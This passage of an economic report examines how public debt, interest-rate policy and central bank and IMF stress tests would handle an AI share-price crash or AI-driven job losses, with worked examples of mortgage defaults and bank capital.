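change in debt ratio = (r − g) × d + p

where r is the interest rate on the debt, g is the growth rate of the economy in current prices, d is the existing debt as a share of output, and p is the deficit before interest payments, also as a share of output.

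If a government's debt equals a year's output and its interest rate is 2 percentage points below the growth rate, it can run a deficit before interest of 2 percent of output indefinitely without its debt rising as a share of output. If the interest rate is 1 point above growth, it needs a surplus before interest of 1 percent to keep that share steady. The BIS reports that interest rates have moved from well below growth to above it in many countries. Yet rich countries' deficits before interest, adjusted for the state of the economy, have averaged 1.9 percent of output since 2022, up from 1.1 percent in the two decades before the pandemic.

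Successful AI would eventually help by raising growth, but interest rates might rise first. Investors who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that this could worsen the finances of heavily indebted governments before any extra tax revenue arrives. They also note that interest rates so far show little sign that investors expect very rapid growth.

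Debt limits some governments much more than others. The United States borrows in its own currency, and in 2020 it borrowed trillions of dollars to support households and businesses. It could do so again, though it might have to accept higher interest rates or more inflation. Replacing all of the $640 billion that shareholders might stop spending after a crash would raise its deficit by 2 percent of output. Poorer countries, and those whose lenders are already nervous, could not borrow on that scale.

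### What lower interest rates can and cannot do

A central bank can respond faster than a parliament. Lower interest rates make it cheaper to buy a house or build a factory, and they tend to lift share prices. After an AI crash, lower rates would act directly on the shareholders and companies that had cut their spending. The wealth effect takes a year or two to reach its full size, which gives the central bank time to act. Chodorow-Reich and his co-authors point out that if central banks respond well, crashes will seem to have little effect on national spending even when the wealth effect is strong.

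Lower interest rates are less useful to people who have lost their jobs. If mortgage rates fell from 6.5 to 4 percent, refinancing could cut the product manager's payments from about $45,500 to $34,400 a year. But a lender would check her income first, and she would not qualify on $45,000 a year. Her former colleagues who kept their jobs would get the cheaper loan. British borrowers would usually benefit sooner, because their rates reset every few years.

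Easier credit could create other work, for example in construction, and total employment might recover. But it could not restore demand for product managers, and it might even encourage employers to automate by making equipment cheaper to finance. Barr notes that tax policy and training, which could do more to share the gains from AI, lie outside the Federal Reserve's remit.

High inflation would make any rescue harder. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) quotes the economist Dean Baker saying that US wages are falling after inflation. A central bank that cut rates quickly in those conditions might protect jobs but let prices rise faster, which would hurt the households with the least savings. The BIS accepts that central banks can ignore a brief jump in energy prices, but thinks they should act if people start to expect lasting inflation. Acting by raising rates would also increase governments'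 interest bills.

An AI crash would reduce demand, which would help lower inflation. If AI succeeded instead, it could lower the prices of many services while data centres pushed up the price of electricity. Barhoumi and colleagues expect these opposing price changes to make inflation figures harder to interpret. They also think unemployment would become a worse guide to an economy's spare capacity once machines did much of the work.

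Central banks can also lend to sound institutions that are facing a run. This works whatever the distribution of income, and may be their most useful tool in a financial crisis. But it was designed mainly for banks, and much of the lending to AI companies comes from private credit funds. Barhoumi and colleagues suggest that central banks may have to lend to the most important of these funds, in exchange for stricter supervision. Without that supervision, fund managers who expect a rescue might take more risk.

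### The shock that concentration makes harder to absorb

Income concentration most clearly weakens an economy's ability to absorb a shock if AI succeeds. Income would move away from the people who pay most of the wage taxes, and many of those hurt indirectly would have almost no savings. Lower interest rates would help the workers who had lost the most the least. Faster growth could pay for generous support, but only if governments collected part of the gains and set up the payments before people ran out of money.

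If AI disappoints, income concentration has a small effect on how well the economy absorbs the shock, and it could help or hurt. Most of the loss would fall on people who can bear it, and central banks know how to respond to a fall in spending. But spending and tax revenue depend more on share prices than they used to. A one-third fall in share prices could cause a recession even if no bank failed, though concentrated ownership would probably make it milder than if middle-income families had held the shares.

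Krueger and his co-authors' results also suggest that the wealth of the top 1 percent is a poor guide to how deep a recession will be. Recessions are deeper where many households have no savings, so a government could make its economy more resilient by improving benefits or helping people build up a few months' savings, even if the largest fortunes kept growing.

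## What the scenarios of central banks and the IMF show

Central banks and the IMF have estimated what might happen if AI disappointed investors. They have mostly described, without numbers, what might happen if AI succeeded and replaced workers. None of their stress tests models how a rising share of income at the top could change how much people borrow or spend.

### Forecasts, scenarios and stress tests

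A forecast is an institution's best estimate of what will happen, so it can turn out to be wrong. A scenario describes a possible future, which need not be likely. A bank can prepare for a severe recession without expecting one, and the preparation is not a mistake if the recession never comes. Some scenarios specify hundreds of numbers, while narrative scenarios describe events only in words.

In a stress test, regulators choose a scenario for unemployment, house prices, share prices and interest rates, then estimate how many borrowers would default, how much each bank would lose and how much capital it would have left. A bank that passes could survive that scenario but might still fail in a different one, and the test does not estimate how likely either scenario is.

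Most stress tests examine each bank on its own. The Bank of England has begun to run system-wide exercises, in which banks, insurers, pension funds and investment funds report how they would respond to the same scenario. Suppose ten funds each plan to raise £500 million by selling loans to insurers. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they require insurers to buy £5 billion of loans. If the insurers plan to buy only £1 billion, most of the funds will need another plan. After the first round, the Bank tells participants how the others reacted and lets them revise their answers.

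### If AI disappoints investors

In January 2026 the IMF forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.3 percent that year. It estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would lower growth by about 0.4 percentage points, to just under 3 percent. That would be a slowdown but far from a global recession.

The correction in the IMF's scenario is probably much milder than a crash. Based on the county-level estimate by Chodorow-Reich and others, a one-third fall in share prices would cut US spending by about 2 percent of US output. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so that alone would reduce world output by about half a percent. Companies would also build fewer data centres, and shareholders elsewhere would spend less, although central banks could offset part of the loss by cutting interest rates.

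Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told members of parliament in July 2026 that the Bank had run a stress exercise on a bursting AI bubble, and that UK growth fell in the exercise. He gave no figures, but said that interest rates might change in response (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

Stephen Blyth, an outside member of the Bank's committee on financial stability, told the same hearing that borrowing to buy AI shares had grown remarkably fast. He gave the examples of hedge funds and leveraged exchange-traded funds, which ordinary investors can buy on the stock market. Many of these exchange-traded funds are designed to return twice the daily change in a share or index, so when prices fall they have to sell shares, as indebted hedge funds do.

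The ECB simulated a severe shock to private credit, which finances part of the AI boom, and found that direct losses at euro area financial institutions would be limited. The Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* reports that losses could be larger for insurers and pension funds if the shock spread to shares, high-yield bonds (bonds of riskier companies) and leveraged loans (loans to companies already heavily in debt).

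An insurer with €100 billion of assets might hold €3 billion of private credit, €10 billion of risky bonds and loans, and €12 billion of shares. If its private credit lost a fifth of its value, it would lose €0.6 billion. If the bonds and loans then fell by 10 percent and the shares by 20 percent, it would lose another €3.4 billion. The insurer's holding of private credit is therefore a poor guide to how much a private credit crisis would cost it.

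In November the ECB took a similar view, judging that banks' direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets is not large but that they have strong links with the funds and insurers that would lose money. Its simulation is better evidence about how losses would spread than about AI itself, because the ECB assumed the shock to private credit instead of deriving it from lower AI profits.

### What the regular bank tests cover

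The Federal Reserve's 2026 stress-test scenario is a severe global recession with no particular connection to AI. US unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10 percent. House prices fall by 30 percent, commercial property prices by 39 percent and share prices by more than half. The scenario covers just over three years, and the Federal Reserve calculates banks' losses over nine quarters.

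The 2025 test gives an idea of how such a recession would affect banks, because unemployment also peaked at 10 percent in its scenario. In that scenario, the 22 banks lost about $550 billion, including $158 billion on credit cards. Their capital fell from 13.4 to 11.6 percent of risk-weighted assets, but every bank stayed above its minimum.

The Bank of England's 2025 test of seven large British lenders was also severe. In its scenario, UK output fell by 5 percent, unemployment rose to 8.5 percent, house prices fell by 28 percent and the Bank's interest rate, Bank Rate, rose to 8 percent. The lenders' capital fell from 14.5 to 11 percent of risk-weighted assets. Banks sometimes pay investors to take on part of the risk of their loans, and Bailey told the Treasury Committee that the Bank's tests assume these arrangements do not work properly.

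These tests are reassuring about how banks would fare if AI disappointed. They assume a larger fall in US share prices than any since the 1930s, along with a deep recession and a property crash. But the tests cover only banks, so they provide much less evidence about the private credit funds and insurers that would take the first losses on AI debt.

### The private-markets exercise

The Bank of England's current system-wide exercise fills part of that gap. It covers private markets, meaning private credit and private equity (investment funds buying whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money). The Bank's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), published in June, sets out a five-year scenario that is about as severe as the 2025 bank test, with a smaller fall in UK output but a slower recovery.

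| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | End of year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK share prices, compared with the start | −30% | −35% | −10% |
| UK output, compared with the start | Falling | −4% | −2% |
| Inflation | Peaks at 7% | Well above 2% | Back near 2% |
| Bank Rate | Rising | Peaks at 7% | 4% |
| Extra interest on high-yield bonds, in points | About 8 | About 12 | Lower |

Unemployment peaks at 7.5 percent after the second year and is still about 7 percent at the end.

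In this scenario, a geopolitical conflict disrupts trade and raises energy prices, causing both recession and inflation. The technology sector is badly hit but does not set off the crisis. Chip shortages and expensive energy slow the development of AI and make it more expensive to use, so the productivity gains that companies expected arrive late. Investors also lower their valuations of software companies because they expect AI to disrupt them.

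The scenario therefore contains parts of both shocks. AI develops more slowly than expected, yet software firms still lose value because of what it might do later. Unemployment rises because companies sell less and borrowing costs more, not because AI replaces workers.

In the Bank's scenario, UK technology companies lose 20 percent of their revenue and half of their share value by the second year. Industrial, property and financial companies suffer the same losses, while energy companies gain, so most of the damage does not come from an AI crash. US shares fall by about 35 percent in the first year, partly because they were already expensive.

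The assumption about interest rates matters more than the one about technology. The software company in the earlier example owed $180 million and could not pay its $18 million of yearly interest after losing a fifth of its revenue. In the Bank's scenario, the same loss of revenue comes with interest rates about 3 percentage points higher, which would add roughly $5 million to the company's yearly interest if its loan had a variable rate. If it had to replace the loan at the 18 percent that risky British borrowers pay in the scenario's second year, it would owe over $32 million a year in interest.

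An AI crash on its own would probably lower inflation and let central banks cut interest rates, so the exercise, though a demanding test of indebted companies, is a poor guide to how such a crash would affect them. It would be a better guide if AI shares fell while energy prices were still high. The Bank of England warned in November that several weaknesses could now cause trouble at the same time.

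The Bank also includes some financial shocks in the scenario. A large foreign life insurer loses so much on private investments that other firms question whether it is sound. Some lenders discover that a borrower has pledged the same asset twice. Investors ask for more money back than certain funds allow, and other funds put off raising new money. The Bank chose these events to see how participants would respond, so they are not predictions. Participants can also calm the market, for example by buying assets cheaply or putting new money into struggling companies.

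The exercise has 46 voluntary participants. Most of the large private-market firms are based outside Britain. The Bank of England wants to know whether they would keep lending to British companies and what would happen to investment and jobs if they stopped. It is not testing whether individual firms would survive. It planned to share interim findings in late 2026 and publish the final report in 2027.

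### If AI succeeds: the IMF's two paths

The most detailed official account of the shock in which AI succeeds came from a workshop that the IMF and a University of Virginia research group held in December 2025. Barhoumi and colleagues published the results in April 2026. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts split into six groups, and each group discussed one path over five years. The groups first worked out what would happen if governments changed nothing, then considered how governments could respond.

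Every group assumed that by the early 2030s AI could do a wide range of mental and physical work, so the participants could concentrate on how fast businesses would adopt it.

| | Baseline | Runaway diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| How AI spreads | Gradually and unevenly, held back by rules, public resistance, and shortages of skills and infrastructure | Fast, across most of the economy |
| Who loses work | Mainly younger workers, while licences, unions and politics protect older ones | Workers in many occupations, and sooner |
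| Growth | Higher, with large differences between industries | Higher still |
| Who gains most | Owners of capital and some highly skilled workers | The same, plus a few very powerful AI firms |
| Main strain | Slow, persistent pressure on government budgets | Household defaults, bank losses and tighter credit |

On the runaway path, job losses leave households unable to pay their debts, and banks that lend heavily to consumers are hit hardest. Banks then lend less, which spreads the damage to people and firms that AI had not affected directly. Companies that borrowed to invest in AI add to the risk, because their equipment may be out of date before they have paid for it. Trading programs that react in similar ways could also make market swings larger.

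Barhoumi and colleagues point out that job losses fall on people who already have loans, while much of the gain goes to new companies and heavy users of AI. A bank's existing customers can therefore become poorer while the economy grows. The bank would benefit only if it also lent to those who gain, but the most successful AI companies can raise money from shareholders or the bond market instead.

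This exercise addresses more directly than any other whether successful AI could cause a financial crisis, but it is weak evidence because it records what about 45 informed people thought could happen. The participants gave no unemployment rate, default rate or bank loss, so their account doesn't show whether banks would lose a tenth of a year's profits or half their capital. They also assumed at first that governments would not react, which makes any bad outcome worse. Barhoumi and colleagues call for further work on some of these points, including stress tests against falling valuations and budget studies in which the labour share keeps shrinking.

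Barr described a similar range of outcomes in a February 2026 speech on AI and the labour market. At one end, companies adopt AI gradually and most workers have time to adjust. At the other is a jobless boom, in which the economy grows quickly while AI replaces workers in many occupations. Barr did not estimate how either would affect banks.

### The ECB's study of AI adoption

In November the ECB published an article on how banks, asset managers and other companies use AI. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026) is mainly about the risks of using AI. Many financial firms depend on the same few suppliers of AI models and cloud computing, so a fault at one supplier could affect all of them at once, even if they use AI for different purposes.

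The article also includes a new indicator of which companies AI could help or harm. A sizeable share of companies are exposed, mostly in information technology and finance (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026). About 20 percent of companies in the European Union used AI in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points from a year earlier.

An indicator like this could be the first step towards a stress test of how banks would fare if AI succeeds, because a bank could use it to find the loans most at risk. But it covers companies, and a bank would also need to know which of its household borrowers work in exposed occupations. The ECB's article examines where the risks lie, and it seems to contain no projected path for job losses or defaults.

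### The Bank of England's plans for an AI shock

Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock Amid Job Loss Fears* (March 2026) reported that the Bank planned to model the effects of a full AI shock, including large job losses. It would also consider adding the results to its regular bank tests, to capture a possible surge in defaults by households and companies. This would be the first official test of a shock caused by AI succeeding.

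The Bank does not seem to have published such a test. The exercise Bailey described in July was about a bubble bursting. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that AI turmoil was one of the subjects the Bank was considering for its next system-wide exercise, but that it had not yet chosen one. Officials had also begun to worry about trading by AI agents, which could all sell at once, and AI models that find weaknesses in companies' computer systems.

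The November report settled only the last of these. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include advanced AI in its 2027 test of operational resilience. That test covers cyberattacks and whether financial firms could keep their services running. It will not show whether laid-off borrowers could repay their mortgages.

System-wide exercises are slow. The Bank launched the current one in December 2025, sent out the scenario six months later and will publish the final report in 2027. If it began an exercise on job losses after that and worked at the same pace, it would probably have results in 2028 or 2029. The Bank could get results sooner by adding an AI scenario to its ordinary bank tests.

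### The exercises side by side

| Exercise | Shock | Who loses income | Household defaults | Share prices | Distribution of income | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF estimate, January 2026 | AI disappoints | Shareholders, then workers | Not estimated | Moderate fall | Not included | About a year |
| ECB private credit simulation | Losses on private credit | Investors | Not included | Fall | Not included | Not stated |
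| Federal Reserve test, 2026 | Global recession | Workers in general | Included | Fall by more than half | Not included | About 3 years |
| Bank of England bank test, 2025 | Inflation and recession | Workers in general | Included | Large fall | Not included | 5 years |
| Bank of England private-markets exercise | Trade and energy disruption | Companies, then workers | Not the focus | UK −35% | Not included | 5 years |
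| IMF runaway path | AI succeeds | Workers AI replaces | Described | Volatile | Described, not calculated | 5 years |
| Barr's jobless boom | AI succeeds | Workers AI replaces | No figure | No figure | No figure | Open |

Only the two exercises in which AI succeeds start with workers losing their jobs to machines, and neither includes any numbers.

### Whether high unemployment is test enough

Regulators could argue that they don't need a special test for AI because borrowers who lose their salaries miss payments whether a recession or AI eliminated their jobs. Banks pass the Federal Reserve's scenario, in which unemployment reaches 10 percent, almost as high as the 10.2 percent in Citrini's fictional memo.

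The unemployment rate doesn't show who loses work or for how long. In most past recessions, workers with less education were more likely to lose their jobs, and they owe less mortgage debt than professionals. If AI mainly replaced office workers, the same unemployment rate would affect more mortgage debt.

Suppose office workers make up half of the workforce and owe 70 percent of mortgage debt. As in the earlier example, a bank has $1,000 billion of mortgages backed by $65 billion of capital, and borrowers who lose their jobs default if they do not find comparable work within nine months. All borrowers paid a 20 percent deposit. The table compares two shocks in which 5.5 percent of workers lose their jobs.

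| | Ordinary recession | AI replaces office workers |
|---|---|---|
| Office workers who lose their jobs | 3% | 8% |
| Other workers who lose their jobs | 8% | 3% |
| Share of mortgage debt owed by people who lose their jobs | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Monthly chance of finding comparable work | 10% | 5% |
| Share of mortgage debt in default | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Bank's loss if house prices fall 30% | $5.2 billion | $12.3 billion |
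| Bank's loss if house prices fall 10% | $1.7 billion | $4.1 billion |

With the same unemployment and the same fall in house prices, the AI shock costs the bank more than twice as much. A regulator who used past recessions to estimate defaults from the unemployment rate would miss the difference.

The severe assumption about house prices makes up for much of this. The ordinary recession with a 30 percent fall in house prices costs the bank $5.2 billion, more than the AI shock does with a 10 percent fall. Even the worst combination costs the bank less than a fifth of its capital. Existing tests therefore probably cover the mortgage losses a large bank would suffer from a few years of AI layoffs, though partly by accident.

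They are less likely to cover credit cards, which are not secured by a house. A test based on past recessions assigns most card losses to people with low credit scores. Professionals have high scores and high credit limits, so they could owe a great deal by the time they stopped paying.

National averages also hide the most exposed borrowers. Bailey told MPs that British household debt was not stretched overall, and other Bank officials agreed. But loans above 4.5 times income have risen from 8 to about 13 percent of new British mortgages, after regulators began applying their limit less strictly to individual lenders. First-time buyers, who have had little time to repay, took out about half of these loans.

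### Concentration, a boom and a longer horizon

In an ordinary stress test, the regulator chooses the path of the economy in advance, so output falls by the same amount whether the top tenth of households receive a third of all income or two thirds. The calculation includes no way for concentration to make households borrow more before the shock or cut their spending more afterwards. The private-markets exercise lets lenders react to one another, but it also starts from a fixed path.

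Researchers at central banks have built models that include part of the missing connection. In the BIS growth model, workers and owners spend different shares of their income, and the Dallas Fed simulation by Hoham and Yang compares recessions under high and low concentration of spending. Neither was designed to calculate bank losses. A regulator could use results from such models to adjust a stress-test scenario, for example by making consumption fall further in a country where many households have no savings, as it does in the model of Krueger and his co-authors.

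Debt taken on before the shock is harder to include. Stress tests start with the loans banks hold today, so they include any borrowing that income concentration has already encouraged. They can't show the extra debt that would build up if AI kept moving income to the top for another ten or twenty years.

No official exercise gives figures for heavy job losses during a share-price boom. In the scenarios with figures, unemployment rises while shares fall. If AI succeeded, companies could report higher profits as they cut jobs, and their shares might rise. This would at first be easier for banks than the usual stress test, because house prices would probably hold up in most cities and companies could raise money easily.

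The boom's fast output growth would also give a central bank less reason to cut interest rates, so borrowers who had lost their jobs would get no relief from lower rates. Rising share prices would increase many investors' capital and make the financial system look stronger than it was. If the boom then ended, house and share prices would fall after many borrowers had used up their savings. In the mortgage example, the bank's loss on the AI shock would rise from $4.1 billion to $12.3 billion if house prices fell by 30 percent instead of 10 percent before the bank had sold the houses.

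The tests may also be too short. In their scenarios, the economy eventually starts to recover, which is reasonable for an ordinary recession. But if AI replaced one occupation after another, losses could still be growing when the test ended.

Suppose a bank has $65 billion of capital and earns $10 billion a year before loan losses. Its loan losses are $4 billion in the first year and rise by $4 billion every year after that. Its capital grows to $73 billion after two years, then falls to $55 billion after five and $23 billion after seven. A two-year test would show a healthy bank because it would end before the slow decline that a five-year test would show. In practice, the bank would have time to stop paying dividends, raise new capital or lend less to people in threatened jobs. Lending less would protect the bank but make it harder for those people to move house or start a business.

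A test of the missing case could assume that office employment falls for seven or eight years, while AI shares rise for the first few years and then halve. It would need to estimate defaults from borrowers' occupations, savings and partners' incomes, as well as from the national unemployment rate. Lenders usually ask about an applicant's job, but the loan records that US regulators use for stress tests mostly describe the loan, the house and the borrower's credit score. Barhoumi and colleagues also want better data on which occupations are exposed to AI and on how much lenders depend on the industries it could disrupt. Without that information, a regulator can choose a severe path for job losses but can't tell which banks lent to the people who would lose their jobs.
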